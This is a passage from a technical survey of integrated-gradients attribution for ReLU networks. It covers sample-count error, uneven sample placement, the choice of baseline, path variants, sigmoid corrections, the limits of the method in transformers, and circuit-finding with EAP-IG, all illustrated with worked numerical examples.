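In the example, the correction is (0.4, −0.4) for n = 5, which changes (4, −0.8) to (4.4, −1.2).

The trapezoid rule therefore helps more when the difference between the gradients at the two ends is large compared with the random part of the error. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that it reduced the number of samples per image by 20 to 40% on average, and they recommend it over the left sum. But for each network, it was less accurate than both the left and the right sum on some images. This can happen because the errors of a left or right sum sometimes cancel by chance. In the example, the right sum gives −1.6 for x₂, which is closer to −1.5 than the trapezoid rule's −1.2.

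### Placing the samples unevenly

If the large jumps are concentrated in one part of the path, it makes sense to put more samples there. Swain and Singhi do this with a method called RiemannOpt. They start from a Taylor expansion of the integrand g, which gives an approximate bound on the error of a left sum:

½ Σⱼ |g′(tⱼ)| (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)²,

where the tⱼ are now the sample points. They estimate |g′| by dividing the difference between neighbouring sampled gradients by the distance between the points, and average the result over all pixels and 200 ImageNet images. A numerical optimizer then finds the sample points that minimize the bound. This happens once per model, and the same points serve for every image.

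The derivation fails when applied directly to a ReLU network. The gradient is constant on each piece, so g′ is zero at almost every point and the bound would be zero, even though the left sum has an error.

The method still makes sense if we replace |g′| with v, the total size of the jumps per unit of length in each part of the path. Where the samples are h apart, a jump is on average h/2 away from the next sample, so the jumps contribute an error of up to about vh/2 per unit of length. Adding this up along the path gives the same expression as before, now with v, so the best spacing is proportional to 1/√v. If all the jumps lie in a known tenth of the path, putting all the samples there makes the bound ten times smaller.

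The estimate of |g′| in RiemannOpt is an imperfect measure of v because two opposite jumps between neighbouring samples cancel when the samples are subtracted. It can therefore miss places where the gradient fluctuates quickly.

Swain and Singhi tested the method on about 40,000 ImageNet images with the classifier InceptionV3. These are the average completeness gaps for ordinary IG, relative to the change in output:

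| Samples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| RiemannOpt | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |

The improvement is large with 16 samples and almost gone with 128. At 16, 32 and 64 samples, doubling the number of evenly spaced samples reduces the gap more than RiemannOpt does, so for ordinary IG the method saves less than half of the gradient evaluations. The fourfold saving highlighted in the paper is for Blur IG, a variant that follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one. With Blur IG, 16 optimized samples have about the same gap as 64 evenly spaced ones.

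These numbers are completeness gaps, so the errors of individual pixels could be much larger. Swain and Singhi acknowledge this and use the gap because they have no exact values to compare with. They say that ExactLine cannot handle InceptionV3 and ResNet, among other networks, because of operations such as attention and layer normalization. But the standard versions of both use batch normalization instead, so they are piecewise linear up to the logits. The obstacle for networks of this size is the computing time and memory ExactLine needs.

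On ordinary IG paths, the gradients changed fastest at about a tenth of the way from black to the full image. Swain and Singhi suggest that this is where the image becomes bright enough for the model to recognize, and that training on images of varying brightness moved this point close to the baseline. The rate of change followed a similar curve for each image, so one set of sample points can work for all of them.

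Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, place more samples where the output changes fastest. They designed this for their own attribution method, which gives more weight to gradients in that part of the path, and report that it makes little difference for ordinary IG. This may be because, by the error formula, the error comes from jumps in the gradient, which need not occur where the output changes fastest. In the example network, the output changes only between t = 1/4 and t = 5/8. The gradient is (2, 0) throughout this stretch, so extra samples well inside it all return the same gradient, while the error comes from the jumps at its two ends.

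### Bounds that assume a smooth gradient

Some recent papers give error bounds for sampled IG that assume a smooth gradient. *IGU-LoRA* (2026), which applies IG to a model's weights instead of its input features, uses the standard trapezoid-rule bound, C₂/(12N²) for N cells, where C₂ is a bound on the integrand's second derivative. A gradient with jumps has no such bound. According to the formula, going from 100 cells to 1,000 would reduce the error by a factor of 100, but the worst-case error from a jump falls only by a factor of ten.

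*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that the gradient is Lipschitz along each straight segment of the path, meaning it changes by at most L times the distance moved. The error of a right sum with m samples is then at most L times the squared length of the segment, divided by 2m. Where the gradient of a ReLU network jumps, it changes by a fixed amount over zero distance, so no finite L exists.

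The 1/m rate still holds, however. For jumps, the bound is the sum of |Jₖ · d| divided by m. Like the original bound, it applies to the completeness gap and not to the error of each feature, because it uses the dot product of the gradient with the whole displacement.

Left and right sums generally converge at a rate of 1/n for smooth functions too, so measuring this rate doesn't show which kind of gradient a model has. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, reports that the completeness gap for its variant of IG roughly halves each time the number of samples doubles. That variant also estimates a derivative by finite differences, and the experiment doesn't separate the resulting error from the sampling error.

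### Sample counts in current software

Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature with 50 points by default. Seldon shows the same settings in its documentation for the Alibi library. The example in Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* documentation also uses 50 steps, but Xplique uses the trapezoid rule and describes it as more accurate than the left sum.

Fifty points is well below the averages of 92 to 278 in the 2019 experiment. That experiment did not test Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which places points close together near the baseline. This spacing may help with image classifiers if their gradients change fastest there. For ReLU networks in general, Gauss–Legendre has no better guarantee than the midpoint rule, which Captum offers as an option.

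Captum can also return a "convergence delta", which its documentation describes as the difference between the total approximated and true integrated gradients. This is the completeness gap, so individual features can have large errors even when the delta is small.

The trapezoid option in some of these libraries introduces a separate error because its weights add up to 1 − 1/n instead of 1. In tdhook, whose code is adapted from Captum's, n points run from 0 to 1, each with a weight of 1/n except the two end points, which have half that weight. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods* has the same weights and names Captum as its origin. Every attribution is therefore scaled by 1 − 1/n, even for a linear model, which makes it 2% too small with 50 points. Multiplying the result by n/(n − 1) corrects the scaling.

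Researchers working with language models often use more samples. These models are generally not piecewise linear, so the jump formula does not apply to them directly, but researchers still have to choose the number of samples. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The completeness gap changed little beyond about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen needed more steps, so the paper used 1,000 for it. *XU-RS* (2026) uses 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

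A fixed number of samples suits some inputs better than others. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, report that the number of steps can drastically change the attributions of a language model, and recommend choosing it separately for each input. In a Japanese paper, *Integrated Gradientsにおける理想の積分ステップ数はインスタンス毎に異なる*, the same group (牧野, 浅妻 and colleagues) found that the usual way of setting the number gave too many steps for more than half of the inputs and too few for some. For ReLU networks, the error bound supports choosing the number separately for each feature as well as each input, because the number of samples that guarantees a given absolute error is proportional to |dᵢ|Vᵢ, which depends on the input, the baseline and the feature.

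## How the baseline decides which regions count

The baseline affects IG through both the displacement d and the starting point of the path, which determines the regions the path crosses and how much of it lies in each. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, likewise write IG as the product of the difference between input and baseline and the average gradient along the path.

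### Three baselines for one input

For the example network at x = (4, 2), three baselines give three very different explanations:

| Baseline | Output there | Displacement | Gradients along the path | Average gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (4, 2) | (0, 0) for 1/4, (2, 0) for 3/8, (1, −2) for 3/8 | (1.125, −0.75) | (4.5, −1.5) |
| (0, 3) | −2 | (4, −1) | (0, −2) for 1/4, (1, −2) for 3/4 | (0.75, −2) | (3, 2) |
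| (3, 1.5) | 3 | (1, 0.5) | (1, −2) throughout | (1, −2) | (1, −1) |

The path from the baseline (0, 3) consists of the points (4t, 3 − t). Along this path, h₂ and h₃ stay on, and h₁ switches on at t = 1/4. At the baseline (3, 1.5), all three units are on, so the path from there stays in the region that contains x.

The attribution of x₁ is 4.5 from the baseline (0, 0) and 3 from the baseline (0, 3), although x₁ rises from 0 to 4 in both cases. The attributions differ only because the two paths cross different regions. The gradient is (2, 0) along three eighths of the path from (0, 0), but nowhere along the path from (0, 3).

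The attribution of x₂ changes sign, from −1.5 to 2, but the average derivative for x₂ is negative for all three baselines. The attribution from the baseline (0, 3) is positive only because x₂ falls from 3 to 2 along the path to x, and lowering x₂ raises the output.

Morasso and colleagues want the sign of an attribution to show whether an increase in the feature favours the class. In their example, a classifier separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and a doctor would like to know whether a larger hippocampus favours the Alzheimer's or the healthy class. With a badly chosen baseline, the sign does not show this. A simple remedy is to report the average gradient next to the attribution, because its sign does not depend on whether the feature rose or fell between the baseline and the input.

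They also warn against baselines far from the data, where the distance can dominate the attributions. In the example network, the baseline (0, B) with B above 2 gives an IG of (3, 2B − 4). The attribution of x₂ is 20 at B = 12 and keeps growing with B, because the output's derivative with respect to x₂ is −2 along the entire path, however long the path is.

### Baselines with an output of zero

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. The near-zero output lets the attributions account for the output itself rather than a difference between two outputs. The baseline must also contain no signal because a photograph of a microscope, altered slightly to fool the classifier, can score zero for "elephant", but attributions from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope.

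Morasso and colleagues look for baselines on the decision boundary, where the network favours neither class. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and then selects one for each input. They tested it on synthetic data.

Many baselines can satisfy the same condition on the network's output and still give different attributions. The example network outputs 0 at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 2.5). The attributions from these baselines are (4.5, −1.5), (3, 0) and (2, 1) respectively, and each pair adds up to 3.

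With the baseline (1, 2), x₂ gets zero attribution because it has the same value at both ends of the path, even though its derivative is −2 along the whole path. A black baseline likewise gives every black pixel zero attribution. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) shows a photograph of a Doberman in which IG highlights the white background but not the black parts of the dog. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) reports that black jets received almost no attribution, although they were the objects the network had classified.

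### Paths that stay in one region

If the baseline and the input have the same activation pattern, the whole path between them lies in one region, because each region is convex. IG is then a single gradient times the displacement, as it is for the baseline (3, 1.5) in the table. Two forward passes can check this, and a third pass that computes the gradient gives exact attributions.

The check misses an important case, the all-zero baseline in a network without biases. The path from this baseline to x also has only one piece, which is why Hesse and colleagues could replace IG with gradient times input, but its two ends have different patterns. At the all-zero input, every unit receives exactly zero and counts as off, while at any later point the pattern is the same as at x. The baseline is a single point, so its different pattern has no effect on the integral.

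In such a network, replacing the zero baseline with a darkened copy of the image, at a fraction s of the original brightness, multiplies every attribution by 1 − s, because the path is a shorter stretch of the same line. The ranking of the pixels stays the same. If the baseline is not a multiple of x, the path can still cross several regions.

A path can also stay where the relevant units are off. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining language models, uses the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with baseline (−1, −1) and input (0, 0). Along the path, the unit's input rises from −4 to −2, so the gradient is zero throughout and both attributions are zero. But the function is 0.1 at (2.1, 0), so x₁ can affect the output.

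Pramanik and colleagues present this as a failure of IG, which it is if the aim is to find features that could change the output. But (0, 0) correctly accounts for the difference between the two outputs, because the output did not change and neither feature affected it along the path. With (3, 1) as the baseline, the unit is on for the first half of the path, and the attributions are (−1.5, −0.5), which account for the fall in output from 2 to 0.

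### Averaging over baselines on the same line

Suppose that the baseline moves along the path towards x, to the point at fraction s. The displacement shrinks to (1 − s)d, and the new path consists of the pieces after s. The two changes combine neatly, since the new attribution is

dᵢ × ∫ₛ¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t d) dt.

Moving the baseline along the path to t = s removes the part of the integral before s. In the example, moving it from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), at t = 1/4, leaves IG unchanged at (4.5, −1.5) because the gradient is zero on the removed part. The displacement falls by a quarter and the average gradient rises by a third, so their product stays the same.

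In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) choose the baseline's position s on the path at random and average the attributions. A piece of the path contributes for every baseline that comes before it, so its weight is its width times the average share of baselines that come before a point in the piece. The paper proves the general result that the gradient at t gets the weight G(t), the probability that s is at most t.

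If s is uniform between 0 and 1, then G(t) = t, and a piece from tₖ₋₁ to tₖ has the weight (tₖ² − tₖ₋₁²)/2. For the example network:

| Piece | Weight in IG | Weight after averaging | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.031 | (0, 0) |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.094 | (2, 0) |
| 1/2 to 5/8 | 0.125 | 0.070 | (2, 0) |
| 5/8 to 1 | 0.375 | 0.305 | (1, −2) |

The attributions (2.53, −1.22) add up to 1.31, which is the output at x minus the average output along the path (1.69). The last region now has 61% of the total weight instead of 37.5%, so the averaging moves the explanation towards the gradient at x. Random sampling is unnecessary because the weights are known and each piece still needs only one gradient.

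Kamalov and colleagues argue that the method also reduces noise. They model the gradient as a fixed signal plus random noise that is independent at every point of the path, and show that uniform averaging cuts the variance of an attribution to a third. In their simulations, the ratio was 0.336 for a linear function, consistent with this result.

But for a linear function, the averaging also halves the attribution, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its original value. Relative to the attribution, the noise therefore grows by about 15%. The method helps when the large gradients lie near x. In the example, the attribution of x₂ falls only from −1.5 to −1.22, so noise of this kind would shrink relative to it.

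### Averaging over different lines

Expected gradients, another variant, averages IG over baselines drawn from the training data. These baselines do not lie on one line, so each has its own path, regions and displacement.

Averaging attributions over several baselines is different from computing them from the average baseline. In the example, the mean of the attributions from (0, 0) and (0, 3) is (3.75, 0.25), but IG from the midpoint of the two baselines, (0, 1.5), is (3.6, −0.6). The two attributions of x₂ have opposite signs. Using a mean image as the baseline and averaging over a set of baseline images are therefore different ways to represent the average of the data.

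The value of 0.25 for x₂ is the average of −1.5 and 2, the attributions from the two baselines. So x₂ has a sizeable effect in both comparisons but looks unimportant in the average. Reporting the spread over the baselines along with the mean would show this.

### Favouring the pieces where the output changes

On many paths, the output rises mostly near the start and then levels off. For one ImageNet photograph, Walker and colleagues show the logit rising from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path from black. IG gives the rest of the path 80% of the weight. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, called this a saturation effect and argued that gradients from the flat part explain the decision poorly. Their method, Left-IG, stops the integral once the output reaches 90% of its final value.

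Integrated decision gradients, the method that Walker and colleagues propose, multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along the path. On a ReLU network this slope is gₖ · d on piece k, so the attribution becomes

dᵢ × Σₖ (tₖ − tₖ₋₁) (gₖ · d) gₖᵢ.

These are the results for the example network from (0, 0):

| Method | Weight of a piece | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | width | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
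| Path-sampled IG, uniform | width × position of its midpoint | 2.53 | −1.22 | 1.31 |
| Left-IG | width, up to 90% of the final output | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Integrated decision gradients | width × slope of the output | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Gradient × displacement | last region only | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The method of Walker and colleagues can violate completeness even when the output never decreases, although they state that it keeps this and the other axioms of IG in that case. For F = 2x, as x goes from 0 to 1, the gradient and the slope are both 2, so the attribution is 4 while the output rises by 2. In general, the attributions add up to the integral of the squared slope. Rescaling them would restore the total, and in the example it would give (3, 0).

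The bigger issue is that Left-IG and integrated decision gradients discard the last piece, so x₂ disappears from the explanation, although the output at x would be higher without x₂. The output is flat on that piece only because the rises in x₁ and x₂ offset each other. A flat output therefore doesn't always mean that the features have stopped mattering.

Path-sampled IG does the opposite and gives the pieces near x more weight. Both changes are meant to improve IG by reducing the influence of unhelpful regions, but they treat different regions as unhelpful.

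Walker and colleagues support their choice with tests on 5,000 ImageNet images. One test blackens the pixels in order of attribution and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence drops. With ResNet-101, the score (lower is better) was 0.181 for IG, 0.148 for Left-IG and 0.108 for integrated decision gradients, and the three methods ranked the same on the two other classifiers. This is good evidence that the method finds pixels whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence. The test uses only the ranking of the pixels, so it cannot detect attributions with the wrong total.

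### Experiments with different baselines

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared the usual baselines for image classifiers: a black image, a blurred copy of the input, uniform and Gaussian noise, and the image that differs most from the input within the allowed pixel values. Morasso and colleagues report that Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found none of these to be the best choice. Later studies in brain imaging, climate science and credit scoring also found that the attributions depend on the baseline. Morasso and colleagues also review a comparison by Arras and colleagues, in which a zero baseline gave poor results and mean images and mean colour values did better.

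Niwarthana and colleagues measured the effect for a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. For each method, they computed attributions from five baselines, all of them the genotypes of real healthy people, and recorded how much the ranks of the top 100 variants varied:

| Method | Variance of the ranks | Typical shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 68,400 | 262 |
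| Expected gradients | 21,300 | 146 |
| Paths through observed genotypes | 14,800 | 122 |

The last column is the square root of the variance. With IG, a variant among the top 100 typically moved by about 260 places when the baseline changed from one healthy person to another. Averaging over baselines reduces the shift, but it is still more than 100 places. The dataset has only 217 people, so a model trained on more data might be more stable.

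It is hard to tell from such experiments which baseline is best, because a test that removes features has to put something in their place, and the replacement is itself a kind of baseline. For example, blackening pixels may favour attributions computed with a black baseline. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore used two tests with opposite biases, one that resets variants individually and one that always replaces the altered genotype with the nearest observed one.

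No one seems to have counted how many regions the paths from different baselines cross for the same input. Sotoudeh and Thakur's region counts for CIFAR-10 all use a black baseline. Repeating their experiment with a blurred copy of the input and with noise as baselines would be straightforward. Hanin and Rolnick showed that the number of regions a line crosses grows with its length. A blurred copy is usually closer to the input than a black image is, so the path from it would probably cross fewer regions.

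The number of regions a path crosses depends on its direction as well as its length. Sotoudeh and Thakur usually found more regions towards an image altered by the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. For one dataset, the median ratio of region density in the adversarial direction to that in random directions was 1.36 for ordinary networks, 1.22 for networks trained on adversarial examples using PGD, and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, which optimizes guaranteed bounds on the output. DiffAI also reduced the overall number of regions the most.

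They also compared the gradient at each image with the gradients in the regions on the path to its altered copy, weighting each region by its share of the path, as IG does. The average difference was over 250%. So even when the baseline looks identical to the input, the path between them can cross regions with very different gradients, and being close to the input is not enough to justify replacing IG with gradient times displacement.

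### The objection that no real input lies on the path

The midpoint between a black baseline and a photograph is a dim photograph, which a classifier may have seen in training, but the midpoint between two photographs is a blend of both, which it probably has not seen. Training constrains the network only near the training data, so the gradients at such blends may be more or less arbitrary, and IG gives them the same weight as any others.

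Niwarthana and colleagues tested each step of this argument. They compared straight paths with paths that lead from one observed genotype to the next. The straight paths ran through much less probable genotypes, where the gradient was 2.5 times as large on average and its variance from step to step was almost ten times as large. The two resulting rankings of the variants had a correlation of only 0.41. Their network contains attention, so the exact sum does not apply to it, but the same thing could happen in a ReLU network.

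Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found a more favourable case. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple convection model with three variables. Because the system's equations are known, they could apply the IG formula to the true equations as well as to the network, using the average state as the baseline. Of the explanation methods they compared with a matching reference of this kind, all but one, including IG, gave attributions whose sizes correlated with the reference at 0.86 to 0.99. The network's gradients were therefore close to the real ones on average, although Higgs and colleagues caution that the paths from the baseline can pass through states without physical meaning. However, with three variables and 128,000 training steps, the data cover the input space far better than photographs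 could cover theirs.

A common reply to the objection is that choosing a baseline means choosing a question, so different baselines should give different answers. Higgs and colleagues describe an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023) with a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the attributions explain why the estimate is 15.4°C and not zero, and they highlight the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850 to 1880 average as the baseline, they explain the warming since then and highlight land areas and mid-latitude oceans. With 2025 as the baseline for 2022, they explain a 0.3°C difference and are small everywhere.

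Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that an attribution without a stated baseline is meaningless, just as a speed is meaningless without something to measure it against. They defend the black image as the natural reference because people and models both read an image from its pixel values, which start at zero. An object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, and Cui and Fan accept these outputs as the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues would instead look for a baseline with an output near zero.

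The reply justifies the dependence on the baseline but not the straight line. The question "why 3 and not 0?" fixes only the two ends of the path and the total to be explained. In the example network, if x₁ first rises from 0 to 4 and then x₂ rises from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 5 and then down to 3, so the attributions are (5, −2). In the other order, they are (3, 0). The straight path gives (4.5, −1.5). All three pairs account for the same change in output from 0 to 3.

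If F is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature's attribution is the change in its own function, whatever the path. The objection therefore matters only to the extent that features interact. Niwarthana and colleagues confirmed this with simulated diseases whose causal variants they had chosen. When the variants acted independently, IG and the paths through observed genotypes found the causal ones about equally well, with scores of 0.61 and 0.62. When the variants interacted, IG scored 0.31 and the paths through observed genotypes scored 0.57.

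### Paths that bend

When a path through a ReLU network's input space is made of several straight segments, the exact sum applies to each segment, and adding the results gives attributions that satisfy completeness. Unlike a straight path, which enters each region at most once because the regions are convex, a bent path can enter the same region several times.

Niwarthana and colleagues build such paths by linking each observed genotype to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route from the baseline to the input. The segments still pass through points between observed genotypes, but each segment is shorter. When they reset variants individually, a test biased against their method, it scored 0.39 on deletion (lower is better), compared with 0.48 for IG. A method based on Shapley values with observed genotypes as the background also scored 0.39, so this improvement does not require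 a bent path.

Salek and Enguehard use the network instead of the data to choose the path. They trained a small ReLU classifier to separate two crescents of points. Its output was almost flat except in a steep strip between the crescents, yet IG gave very different attributions to points with the same output. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler network,

F = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2),

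which rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ − x₂ goes from 1 to 2. The inputs (4, 0) and (12, 8) both have an output of 1, and both lie in the same flat region. From the baseline (0, 0), the attributions are (1, 0) for the first and (3, −2) for the second. Both paths spend a quarter of their length in the steep strip, but the second one crosses it at a slant, so both features change a lot inside the strip and their effects largely cancel.

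Salek and Enguehard regard this as an artefact and look for paths that avoid steep regions or cross them as directly as possible. A path that crosses the strip at a right angle gives (0.5, 0.5) for both inputs. The attributions are now consistent, but x₂ gets half of the credit at (4, 0), although its value there equals its baseline value. This happens because the path lowers x₂ inside the strip and raises it again where the output is flat.

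Whether a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input can receive attribution is a choice, not merely a defect of one method. If the path lets a feature leave its baseline value and return to it, a black object can receive attribution even with a black baseline, which is what Salek and Enguehard want. Niwarthana and colleagues deliberately exclude this by using only paths through genotypes that keep the shared value wherever the baseline and input agree, so a variant that is the same in both gets zero attribution.

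Salek and Enguehard also propose an axiom that rules out cancellation by requiring the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output. They state that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a shortest path, where length is measured by how much the output changes along the way. This is not true in general, because some functions produce cancellation on every path. For F = 2x₁ − x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the attributions (2, −1), whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1.

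Zhuo and Ge use the network to construct both the path and the baseline. They repeatedly change the input so that the network's internal representation of it moves closer to that of an image from another class, and they use the final point as the baseline. The explanation then concentrates on features that separate the two classes for this network. But the search resembles constructing an adversarial example, which Sundararajan and colleagues advise against using as a baseline. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements also suggest that paths in adversarial directions can cross more regions than usual.

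### What attributions cannot reveal with any baseline

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on complete and linear attribution methods, such as IG and Shapley values, that a better baseline does not remove in general. For any sufficiently flexible class of models, such as neural networks, a rule that uses only the attributions to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output does no better than random guessing in the worst case.

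One feature is enough to see why. These three functions are all 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2:

| Function | Attribution of x | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| x − 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) | 1 | −1 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in each case, so the attribution carries no information about the slope. With more features, a network can still have almost any behaviour near x without a change in its attributions. The part of the path in the last region can be so short that its gradient has almost no weight, and the parts in other regions can offset its contribution.

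The theorem does not rule out that attributions are useful for some networks or purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task, then testing the model on it directly, which can work better than using an attribution method. For instance, to find out what a small change in x₂ does, one can change x₂ slightly and run the network again.

If the baseline and x have the same activation pattern in a ReLU network, the attributions do determine the local behaviour. For every feature that differs between the two, dividing its attribution by its displacement gives the exact derivative at x. This condition can be checked by comparing the two patterns, but not from the attributions alone.

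## Where the exact sum stops holding

The sum is exact only if the gradient is constant on each piece of the path. A sigmoid on the output breaks this condition, and so do most layers of a transformer. The gradient must also exist at almost every point of the path, and it doesn't when the path runs along a boundary between regions.

### Explaining a probability instead of a logit

Suppose a classifier turns its logit F into a probability P = σ(F), where σ(F) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). By the chain rule, the gradient of P is σ′(F) times the gradient of F. The gradient of F is constant on each piece, but σ′(F) varies with F, from 0.25 at F = 0 to 0.045 at F = 3. One gradient per piece therefore no longer gives the exact integral.

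The repair needs no extra gradients. On piece k, the logit changes at the constant rate gₖ · d, so the integral of σ′(F) over the piece is the change in P divided by gₖ · d. If ΔPₖ is that change, the piece adds

ΔPₖ × gₖᵢdᵢ / (gₖ · d)

to the attribution of feature i. In other words, the features share each change in probability in proportion to gₖᵢdᵢ, their contributions to the change in the logit. The shares add up to 1, but some can be negative.

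If gₖ · d = 0, the logit and the probability are constant on the piece, and the formula becomes 0/0. The gradient of P is also constant, so the piece adds (tₖ − tₖ₋₁) σ′(F) gₖᵢdᵢ. When gₖ · d is very small but not zero, using this expression at the midpoint of the piece avoids dividing one tiny number by another.

For the example network with a sigmoid on its output, the path from (0, 0) to (4, 2) gives:

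| Piece | Logit | Probability | Added to x₁ | Added to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0 to 2 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 5/8 | 2 to 3 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 5/8 to 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Total | | | 0.52 | −0.07 |

The attributions add up to 0.45, the rise in probability.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit changes the relative sizes of the attributions as well as their scale. The attribution of x₂ is −50% of the total for the logit but only about −15% for the probability, because σ′ is small where x₂ affects the logit.

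Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proportionality axiom requires this kind of sharing. If a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value. IG is the only method that satisfies this axiom and four others. On one piece, the probability depends only on a weighted sum of the features, so the axiom applies once the features are rescaled.

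With two classes, softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, so the same repair works. With more classes, several logits change at different rates, so there is no single logit change to divide among the features. But each logit is still linear in t on a piece, so the logits' values at the two ends determine how much weight each logit's gradient should get. The weight of logit j is the integral of ∂P/∂Fⱼ over the piece. This integral usually has no simple formula, but it involves only the logits, so a program can compute it very accurately with very little computation. One backward pass with these weights then gives the piece's contribution to every feature's attribution.

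### Why a whole transformer has no exact sum

A transformer contains several operations that are not linear on any region. An attention layer scores pairs of tokens by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors. If the layer's input follows a straight path, the queries and keys are linear in the path parameter t, so the scores are quadratic in t. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the gradient changes continuously along the path.

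Layer normalization, unlike batch normalization at inference, divides a vector by the standard deviation of its own entries, which is the square root of a quadratic in t. GELU, a common replacement for ReLU, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so its slope changes smoothly instead of jumping at a single point. SwiGLU, which many recent language models use, multiplies one linear function of the input by a smooth function of another linear function.

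One such layer rules out the exact sum for the whole model, because the layers after it receive a curved path. IG remains well defined and complete. Without ReLUs, the gradient is also smooth, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature can again outperform the midpoint rule once the samples are close enough together to capture the gradient's changes.

With an all-zero baseline, normalization can make those changes very abrupt. Take a single feature normalized as x/√(x² + 10⁻⁶), where the small constant prevents division by zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to almost 1, but 90% of the rise happens in the first 0.2% of the path. With 50 samples, a left sum gives an attribution of 20 and a midpoint sum gives 0.02.

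### What stays exact inside a transformer

A single MLP layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately, still has exact attributions if the path runs between two inputs to that layer. Let h′ and h be the layer's input vectors on two prompts, and let the quantity to explain be a fixed linear function of the layer's output. With ReLU units, this is a network with one hidden layer, so the units' values at h′ and h determine the attributions. GELU units also work, with (GELU(z) − GELU(z′))/(z − z′) as each unit's multiplier, where z′ and z are the unit's pre-activations at h′ and h. A SwiGLU unit requires one numerical integral because it multiplies two factors that both change along the path.

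These attributions explain what the layer adds to the model's computation. They leave out how the tokens produced h and how later layers use the result.

Researchers can also hold the attention weights and normalization factors fixed at their values at x. Attention then becomes a fixed average and normalization a fixed linear map. If the MLP layers use ReLU, the whole model is then a ReLU network, and the exact sum applies to it.

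Fixing the attention weights at their values for x gives a different model, which matches the original at x but usually not at the baseline. Suppose the output is σ(x₁) × x₂, where x₂ is the information at some token and σ(x₁) is the attention to it. If x₁ rises from 0 to 1.1 while x₂ stays at 4, the output rises from 2 to 3, and IG attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. With the attention weight fixed at 0.75, the output is 3 at both ends and both attributions are 0. Fixing the weights leaves out every effect an input has by changing where the model attends.

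### Integrated gradients on internal activations

Many researchers use IG inside language models to find circuits, small parts of a model that carry out a particular task. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges carry each node's output to later nodes.

In the prompt for one standard task, Amy and Laura get a snack and Laura gives it to someone. The correct output is "Amy". A corrupted prompt replaces the second "Laura" with a third name. To test an edge, researchers run the model on the original prompt, replace the edge's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt, and measure the change in output. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and GPT-2 XL has over 2.2 million, so testing every edge takes a lot of compute.

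Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects together by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. It can miss an important edge if the gradient is close to zero, just as the gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) was zero at x = 2 even though x affects the output. EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, instead averages the gradient along a path, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline.

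*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines this path between the two inputs, so the same few passes through the model can score every edge. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) instead defines it between the two values of the edge's own activation.

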